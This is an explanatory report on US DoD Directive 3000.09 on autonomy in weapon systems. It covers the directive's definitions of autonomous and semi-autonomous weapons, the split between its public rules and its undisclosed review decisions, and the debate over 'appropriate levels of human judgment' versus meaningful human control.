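# DoD Directive 3000.09: Public Rules for Autonomous Weapons and Secrecy About Individual Systems

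## What the directive is and which parts of the system are public

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no further human input. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version on 21 November 2012. On 25 January 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the revised version that replaced it. The department, often called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

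Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary by the think tank CNAS on the revised text. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) noted that no country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons before the directive. It came out two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released a report of their own. Shortly before the directive's tenth anniversary, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) still counted it among the very few national policies on such weapons that the public could read.

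### An order inside one department

A DoD directive is an order from the department's leaders to their own organization. It is one of five types of "issuance" described in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the instruction that governs these documents. Directives set policy, assign responsibilities and delegate authority. Only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary may approve one, except for some organizational charters. Lower-ranking officials sign the instructions and manuals that contain most of the detailed procedure. Under the 2026 rules, an ordinary directive should be no longer than 12 pages and contain no procedures. The 2023 directive does not fit that format, because it runs to about two dozen pages and includes a full set of review guidelines.

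The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies only to the department's own components, which include the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, and the combatant commands that run operations. It does not list the Central Intelligence Agency or weapons manufacturers, and it affects manufacturers only through the department's choices about what to develop and buy. To impose requirements on the public or another agency, the department has to use the Code of Federal Regulations, the compilation of binding federal rules.

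The directive is internal department policy, not a statute or treaty. The department's leaders can amend it on their own authority, although a later law requires them to notify the congressional defense committees when they do. It creates no obligations toward other states. It is subordinate to statutes and the law of war, and it requires lawyers to review each planned weapon for consistency with both.

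The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless officials renewed it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. An amendment of May 2017, which appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), only updated office titles and references. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office at the time of the 2023 revision, said one reason for the revision was that such guidance needs updating every ten years or so, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. An unnamed official told the Pentagon's own news service that the new text was "a clarification, not a major change", according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023).

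The Pentagon cleared both versions of Directive 3000.09 for public release, though it could have withheld them. Directives are not automatically public. The office responsible for an issuance decides whether to seek its release, and some issuances are classified, in which case the department's public website shows only a number and perhaps a title. The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum outside the issuance process, and under the 2026 instruction the website restricts even unclassified memorandums of this kind to holders of a department access card.

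### What the directive is for

The directive's stated purpose in both versions is to assign responsibility for autonomous functions in weapons and to set guidelines to minimize "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2023 version also creates a working group to support the senior officials who review certain weapons.

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fire) allow. A Federation of American Scientists (FAS) note on the directive's 2012 release drew attention to how many causes of failure the drafters considered, including human error, bad code, jamming, decoys, enemy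 cyberattacks and tampering in the supply chain.

Suppose a munition's software mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher and destroys it. That is an unintended engagement, which the guidelines are meant to make rare. If the same munition instead destroys a real launcher of the kind its commander sent it to find, nothing has failed, even if no one approved that particular strike. The lack of human approval for each strike is not in itself the harm that the guidelines address.

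The 2023 glossary defines "minimize" as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. This differs from the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. Someone therefore has to decide what risk is acceptable for each weapon, and the published text does not include that judgment.

Hicks presented the revision as evidence of a commitment to develop and use weapons responsibly and lawfully. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of these weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a rule can be a sincere attempt to stop weapons from malfunctioning and still leave open whether anyone should build them.

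### How classification works

US classification rests mainly on *Executive Order 13526*, which the Obama administration issued in 2009. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns or controls if it belongs to a listed category and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The categories include "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. The three levels are Confidential, for information whose release could cause damage; Secret, for serious damage; and Top Secret, for exceptionally grave damage.

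To see such material, a person needs a security clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. For example, an Air Force engineer with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to see test data on a Navy weapon unrelated to the engineer's job. Special access programs restrict access further for the most sensitive work.

Members of Congress receive clearances automatically when they are elected, according to an Air Force instruction that FAS quoted. House members, but not senators, must swear an oath of secrecy before they see classified material. Congressional aides generally need clearances, and the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) gives the normal limit as two cleared staff in each member's personal office, with one more for senators on certain committees. Ordinary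 citizens, journalists and academics without clearances have no access to classified material.

Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide violations of law or spare an agency embarrassment, and they must set a date or event for declassification. They should leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, though this last rule creates no rights that a court could enforce.

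Under a little-known provision, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. A list of weapons that have passed a particular review could therefore be classified even if the public already knew about every weapon on it.

### The two tiers

DoD publishes its rules for autonomous weapons but not how it applies them to particular weapons. The table shows the public and non-public parts side by side.

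| Subject | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The definitions of autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapon systems | The list of weapons that officials have reviewed |
| Human involvement | The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The targeting logic and rules of engagement for a given weapon |
| Decision | The offices whose heads must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding | The outcome of each review, whether approval or refusal |
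| Evidence | The criteria that these officials must check | The test results that they check |
| Exceptions | The categories of weapon exempt from senior review, and the power to waive it | The weapons that have benefited |

Information can be withheld without being classified. The directive doesn't order officials to keep review decisions secret, but it doesn't require them to publish the decisions either, which has much the same effect for an outsider. When officials conclude that a weapon is exempt from senior review, the 2023 directive calls for a record of that conclusion, but the record stays inside the acquisition system. The "transparent" systems that the Department of Defense requires are meant to be transparent to people inside the department. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel", and displays must give operators transparent feedback on what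 a weapon is doing.

Under the public criteria, reviewing officials must verify before formal development that a weapon's design and intended use, including its logic for selecting and engaging targets, account for the risk to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they must verify that testing has assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that training and interfaces allow operators to follow the applicable rules of engagement. A reader can therefore infer that a file on these points should exist for every weapon that has gone through the process, but can't tell from the criteria what the file contains or whether it is any good.

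The boundary between what is public and what is secret has occasionally shifted slightly. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) cited that statement and reported that it was unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated that March, notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons at all.

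### Not a ban

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who selects the target or targets before the weapon attacks. People still misread the public rules, usually by thinking that they do one or the other. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous category, which is only part of what the directive covers.

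According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The Service also explains that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, and then releases a weapon that selects the individual targets itself, may meet this standard without ever seeing those targets.

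People inside the Pentagon have also misread the directive. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, called him "simply wrong." Opponents of the weapons misread the directive too. Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects that description. Other early readers thought the directive imposed a ten-year pause or promised that a human would always make the decision to kill. ICRAC's *US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead*, an article from a group that campaigns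 for robot arms control, disputes those readings.

The wording of the 2012 text probably caused some of the confusion about what the directive allows. It listed ways weapons "may" be used, including as defensive systems that are supervised by humans and do not select people as targets. A hurried reader could take this for a complete list of what was allowed and miss the next paragraph, which required senior officials to approve everything else. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the revision was meant to make clear that the list contained exemptions from senior review, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do". He also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023). A later War on the Rocks article, by someone who worked on the 2023 update, still listed among the myths about the policy that it bans autonomous weapons and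 that it requires a human in the loop.

The directive sets out a review procedure instead of a ban. If the reviewers withhold approval, the flow chart in the 2023 text leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." This refusal prohibits that particular weapon, but the Pentagon does not announce it. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The text does not show whether the United States would field, for example, a drone that hunts enemy soldiers on its own, only who would decide and what they would have to check.

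The directive can also be revised. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security ordered a new version. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memorandum as a push to speed up adoption while updating governance and oversight. But the combination of public rules and undisclosed decisions about how they are applied goes back to 2012. Whatever the wording of a given version, this combination raises the question of what a public rule achieves when its applications are hidden.

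## Which weapons the published definition covers

The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking. The definition covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons, and it does not mention artificial intelligence or set a threshold of computing power.

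An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement, including after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead. A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so it should not attack without that selection.

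The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these categories to the popular phrases "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop". In the glossary, every operator-supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon, so the phrases are useful but wrongly suggest three separate categories. The 2023 version shortened "human operator" to "operator", which changes little because, as Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, the glossary defines an operator as a person, so a second machine cannot fill the role.

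A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack. The Congressional Research Service therefore describes the definitions as based mainly on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the weapon is.

The definition can cover a decades-old weapon and exclude a newer one that uses AI. The Phalanx, a ship-mounted Gatling gun, has been in Navy service since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), an operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track. In that mode the gun is an autonomous weapon, though its algorithms are decades old. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike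 airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) reports that these drones had enough onboard AI to correct their flight path after losing the radio signal and to identify and prioritize targets. But operators had picked the target groups on their screens, so the drones are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

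### A tank formation and a model of tank

An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, so the line between the categories depends heavily on what counts as a group. The 2023 glossary defines it as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a type, such as a model of tank, does not count. An operator therefore selects a group by marking six tanks crossing a bridge, but not by entering the name of a model and leaving the weapon to find a tank of that model.

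Without this rule, the Pentagon could classify almost any autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous by describing its targets broadly enough. The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target groups" but did not define it, and Scharre writes that it caused considerable confusion. He considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 directive because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

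The published definition does not settle every case. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The article suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with selecting the formation, and that it is unclear who would answer for an unlawful strike.

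The glossary does not limit how large or spread out a group can be, or how old the operator's selection can be. Its wording suggests one way to approach the scattered tanks, by looking at what the drones can recognize. If they have tracked the original vehicles and can tell them from others, they are still pursuing what the operator selected. If they can recognize only the model, a tank of the same model that was never in the formation would look the same to their sensors, so the swarm is in practice searching for a type of tank. This is only a reading of the text, and Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon itself interprets the term.

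### A missile that locks on after launch

Pilots fire some missiles before the missiles' sensors have detected a target. Horowitz gave an example in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires at an enemy radar, believing it is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker (the sensor that guides it), detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch.

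This is a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator selected the target before firing. The glossary expressly places "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions in that category, but only if the crew follows tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it turns on, will have only the selected targets within its "acquisition basket", the area in which it can pick up a target.

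Maximizing the probability that the missile hits the selected target does not guarantee that it will. A second radar might come on nearby and draw the missile away, or, as Horowitz told Schneider, the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. A strike on the wrong radar would be an unintended engagement, but it would not change the missile's category. The condition also makes the classification depend partly on how crews use the missile. If a crew fires it toward a valley in the hope that some radar will come on, the crew has not selected a target, and the missile is hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon.

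A smarter seeker does not by itself make a missile autonomous under the definition. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target and that nobody can overrule after launch. He says it differs from the existing AIM-120 in having a smarter seeker. The new missile is in the same category as the AIM-120 as long as the pilot picks the aircraft to attack, but it is autonomous if the pilot only sends it to look for enemy fighters in general.

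### A munition that searches for any tank of one type

A loitering munition is a drone that can wait or search over an area and then destroys itself in hitting a target. Horowitz described to Schneider how such a munition might use an algorithm trained to recognize, for example, Russian tanks from images. After launch, the munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and checks successive images until the algorithm classifies an object as a Russian tank. The munition then attacks that object.

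This munition is autonomous because the software selects the particular tank. A person has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but a type of tank is not a specific target group. If an operator can watch the search and call off the attack, the munition is operator-supervised but still autonomous. Confining the search to a small area for half an hour does not change the category either, because the Department of Defense requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend.

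The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy homes in on the same kind of signal as the pilot's anti-radar missile, but if nobody picks a particular radar for the Harpy before launch, the definition covers the Harpy and not the missile.

The definition also sets a lower bar for autonomy than some commentators do. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, maintains that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande have a higher standard in mind,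 a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS and chooses how to strike. The directive doesn't require any of that, so a munition that follows a preset route to a preset area qualifies if it selects its own target.

### A drone with two modes

A drone that can operate in either way is harder to classify because the two definitions use different tests. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone whose software could choose targets, but whose users always choose them, fits both definitions.

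Just Security discusses the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril. When they work together through Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which corresponds to the operator-supervised category. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the drones could be autonomous weapons, but that users reportedly operate them as semi-autonomous ones.

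Under the Department of Defense rules, a weapon's classification depends on its planned use. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous when the department decides whether it needs senior review, the extra approval by top officials. A weapon can avoid that review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The Altius drone is therefore autonomous if the Pentagon plans to use its autonomous functions to pick and attack targets, even occasionally, and semi-autonomous if the plan is that an operator will always choose the targets, whatever the software might be capable of.

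Under Scharre's slightly stricter reading, any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review. He cites the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defense system, which both have modes with varying levels of autonomy. The two readings differ only when a weapon has an autonomous mode that doctrine forbids soldiers to use. The looser reading seems to fit the text better, since the stricter one would leave the word "intended" with no effect.

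The classification also depends on what keeps the operator in charge. If the software will not release the weapon without an operator's consent, the drone cannot attack alone in that configuration and is semi-autonomous by either test. If only a manual requires that consent, the classification depends entirely on intention. Just Security attributes the restraint on the Altius to both system design and operating procedure, so it's not clear how much of the restraint a unit could remove by changing its procedures.

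When an intention of this kind excuses a weapon from senior review, officials should record it before formal development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run operations, must then use the weapon consistently with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Without specific approval, they may not use or modify it in a way that would require senior review. For example, a commander would violate the directive by switching on a dormant autonomous mode to hunt enemy vehicles without that approval.

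A test of capability alone might cover a large part of the existing arsenal, which is a good reason to define the category by intention. The anti-radar missile discussed above "can", in a plain sense, attack a radar that nobody chose, and so can many other homing weapons. Horowitz likewise told Schneider that it is hard to talk about limits on AI in weapons without inadvertently including munitions that militaries have used since the 1980s. The drawback of defining the category by intention is that two identical drones can belong to different categories because of what someone wrote in a file.

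### Why outsiders often cannot classify a weapon

A reader can classify a weapon from the directive and a photograph only in easy cases. An unguided shell falls outside the rules. There is little doubt about the Phalanx's category because Horowitz has publicly described its automatic mode. A photograph of a loitering munition might show a camera, wings and a warhead, but it wouldn't show whether the operator has to approve a target, which modes the Pentagon intends to use or what the crew's procedures require.

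The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is the best-known example of this difficulty. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against logistics convoys and retreating forces, without a data link between operator and drone. Some analysts inferred that it had been fully autonomous. According to Just Security, the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes.

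The missing data link does not resolve the dispute, because semi-autonomous weapons can ordinarily keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could do this. The answer for the Kargu-2 depends on whether an operator had selected the convoys before the connection ended, and neither wreckage nor a video of the impact is likely to show that.

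A software update can also make a weapon autonomous without changing how it looks. The Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a human pilot who oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation with updated autonomy software, which commanders could authorize to find and attack enemy bombers on a mission. "Enemy bombers" is a class of target, so an aircraft used this way would be autonomous. Under the directive, that change would make it a candidate for senior review.

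Companies' own descriptions can't safely replace the missing facts either. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The marketing for the Altius drone describes a person "on the loop," while the interview says a person must make the final decision, and these accounts would put the same drone in different categories. The Pentagon's internal record of intended use could resolve such conflicts, but outsiders cannot see it.

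### What the directive leaves out

Some systems lie outside the directive however much they do without an operator. This goes further than an exemption from senior review, because the directive's testing and design requirements do not apply to them either. The Department of Defense excludes:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
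- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded explosive ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

It is not surprising that the directive excludes unguided shells, which do not seek targets, and wire-guided missiles, which an operator steers. The exclusion of mines is less obvious, because a mine may lie in the ground for years and go off when a vehicle or a person triggers it, with no operator involved. Whether that amounts to "selecting" a target is debatable, but the exclusion means the Pentagon does not have to settle the question for this directive.

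The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so whether it covers an aircraft depends on what the aircraft carries. Scharre notes that the directive does not cover a surveillance drone that flies itself and recognizes vehicles. If the Air Force fitted the same drone with missiles, the directive would apply.

The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, even though it covers other weapons that use no physical force. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of non-kinetic force. A jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt can therefore be an autonomous weapon system, unlike a program that chooses which computer networks to disrupt. International talks went in a similar direction. Gubrud (2015) reported a feeling that the UN meetings in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons should concentrate on physical force and stay out of the continuing arguments over the legality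 of cyber weapons.

### Software that proposes targets

The last item on the list, systems that are not weapons, determines how the directive treats software that combines sensor data and recommends what to strike. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is the main example. Horowitz described it to Schneider as a dashboard that combines classified and open information for commanders and may generate increasingly specific recommendations. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal program of record, according to CSIS.

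Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser in this field, state that such tools "are not weapon systems" in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They divide military action into the decision to start an operation, the targeting process during it and the use of particular weapons. They place decision support software in the targeting process. People then decide whether to accept a recommendation and pass the target to the operators of a weapon. On their account, the software falls into none of the three categories of weapon system because people make that decision.

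The boundary is less clear in the text than in this description. A semi-autonomous weapon's functions may include pointing out potential targets to an operator. The directive covers software that does this inside a missile launcher's fire-control system, because the software is part of a weapon, but it might not cover much the same software on a headquarters screen. The glossary does not help, because it refers readers to a separate Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

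### Whether the definition should cover targeting software

Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want to extend the definition. They note that the directive's test already concerns the human role in targeting rather than what the system is made of, yet people still apply the category to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and Bondar and Mande expect it to do so soon without an operator. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or is software that commands one.

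Bondar and Mande's evidence comes largely from Ukraine, where drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single small drone strike typically takes three to six people, and Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, which it coordinates through battlefield software called Delta. This is convincing evidence that the software is central to the fighting, but not that it already chooses and attacks targets alone. Bondar and Mande expect it to make autonomous decisions across the whole process only "eventually".

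Their proposed definition is also narrower than some of their claims for it. They write that it would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but a tool that only recommends targets does not engage them, and a person intervenes before the strike. The definition would therefore not cover Maven as Horowitz and Kahn describe it. The new wording would matter when software sends a target straight to a munition, which then attacks. One could argue that the current definition already covers that case, if the software and the munition together count as one weapon system, but the new wording would remove the doubt.

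In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defense policy bill that would have the Pentagon revise the directive to also cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that this included operational planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" and linked it to the Pentagon's heavy use of such tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) found the House draft less specific than the Senate committee's version and more deferential to the Pentagon.

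Small changes in wording can greatly change which weapons a definition covers. One Senate bill before Congress in 2026 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon that identifies a tank by itself and then waits for an operator's order would seem to qualify, although it is semi-autonomous under the directive. Another Senate bill kept the directive's "select and engage".

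One argument for the present definition is that targeting software and autonomous weapons fail in different ways. A munition may mistake a bus for a tank, and the Pentagon can test for that error before fielding the weapon. Horowitz told Schneider that the worry with a commander's dashboard is automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability warrants. He considers this a more important risk than a rogue drone swarm and thinks it is greatest among senior leaders, who are not necessarily covered by the training and procedures that apply to troops in the field. A weapons review seems poorly suited to correcting automation bias. A definition that included every planning tool would also be less useful for identifying which weapons can attack on their own.

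The working description in the UN talks would not cover AI decision support either, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Some participants in the debate argue that such software raises similar concerns and belongs within the talks' mandate, and they point to Israel's reported use of it in Gaza.

Horowitz and Kahn are defending a definition that their former office revised, but their distinction between a recommendation and a weapon is sound as long as a person really decides whether to act on the recommendation. The glossary sets no minimum level of scrutiny for that decision. An operator who approves a target within seconds because the software ranked it first has apparently selected it, just as if they had studied it for an hour.

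## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." The sentence is the same as in 2012, except that "shall be designed" became "will be designed". At a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended, an unnamed Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide. Scharre comments that a change to the "appropriate levels" standard itself would have been very significant, because the phrase had become a centerpiece of the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

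The directive requires designers to build weapons that *allow* human judgment. This judgment concerns the decision to use force, not the steering of the weapon. The text gives no number, list or ranking to show which level is appropriate.

### Separate duties for the people who use the weapon

A different clause requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. The clause does not mention judgment. Suppose a munition has a clear display, a limit on its search area and a way to call it back, and a commander launches it without reading the latest intelligence. The munition still meets the design standard, and any wrongdoing by the commander would be a failure of care or a breach of the law of war.

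Two other provisions partly close this gap. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. For weapons that use AI, the directive incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". Those principles don't cover an older weapon whose automatic mode uses no AI, though its users must still take appropriate care. According to Liang, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise the judgment, and would specify what that involves.

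### The US government's 2018 explanation

The United States' working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* is probably the fullest official account of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US delegation submitted it on 28 August 2018 to the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and the office of the Pentagon's general counsel hosts the text online. The paper describes the 2012 directive, but the 2023 version kept the phrase.

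The paper describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, domains and types of warfare, operational contexts, and even functions of the same weapon. On an air defense battery, for example, a computer might calculate the intercept while a person decides whether the approaching aircraft is hostile. The vagueness is deliberate, and according to Just Security, a 2016 US statement to the UN uses the same reasoning.

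The appropriate level of human judgment is sometimes low. The paper cites the Phalanx gun and the Aegis and Patriot air defense systems, which can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It predicts more such cases as engineers improve autonomous functions. By contrast, Horowitz considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons to create and test, because it could meet so many different circumstances and targets. He expects that it would need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower mission. In general, he considers autonomy easier to reconcile with human accountability on a "cleaner" battlefield, such as open sea or sky. On this account, the appropriate level depends heavily on how likely the machine is to be wrong, which readers would have to learn from test data rather than the published text.

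The paper acknowledges that the standard reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" whose software makes targeting "decisions". People assess whether a target is lawful, so the machine does not have to. They then restrict the machine to act within that assessment, for instance by confining it to certain boundaries or having it respond only to a radio frequency that enemy radars emit and civilian objects generally do not.

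### Manual control and the loop

A person can control a weapon completely and still exercise hardly any judgment. In the paper's example, an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends is exercising "little, if any, judgment over the use of force." Automation can help operators exercise judgment by freeing them from basic tasks. The paper gives the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

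The button example is convincing. The aircraft example proves less because no pilot wants to fly into a hillside, so the pilot's intention is never in doubt. But a commander who sends a munition to look for tanks may have formed no intention about the particular vehicle it finds or the farm next to it.

"Human in the loop" is different again, and its meaning depends on which loop the speaker means. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the AIM-120 air-to-air missile as an example. The human is outside the loop if it covers only the missile's choice of course, but inside it if it includes the decision to fire at the target aircraft.

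The 2023 directive intentionally omits the phrase "human in the loop," according to Horowitz. The Pentagon does use the phrase for nuclear weapons, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but officials keep attributing it to the directive as well. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This fits the directive's standard only in the loose sense that a person always authorizes the operation.

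### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" instead. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because the word covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. The 2018 paper says that control can be a useful means of complying with the law of war but is not an end in itself.

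The 2023 revision also removed several uses of the word "control" from the directive. One was in the 2012 text's warning about failures that could let unauthorized parties gain control of a weapon. The official who briefed Human Rights Watch and other groups said the deletion was "for technical accuracy", and that people had been asking how control differed from judgment.

People can exercise meaningful human control over a weapon without watching it throughout its flight. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes three widely accepted forms of control: limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment of use, and interaction between human and machine during use. Only the third requires anyone to stay in contact with the weapon. The US objection is therefore strong against a rule requiring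 constant supervision, but much weaker against a rule that planners could satisfy before launch.

The UN experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combines the two vocabularies and would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, a bar on the weapon significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, and a means of deactivation or self-destruction. US allies also mix their terms. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British doctrine refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

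Just Security considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment." Some supporters of meaningful human control care little about the exact words. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) was willing to accept either phrase, but called for explicit prohibitions on weapons that inherently lack such control and on weapons that target people. It also called for the draft to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. By August the draft included a requirement of this kind, as a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) noted. The directive imposes some similar duties but does not prohibit any type of weapon.

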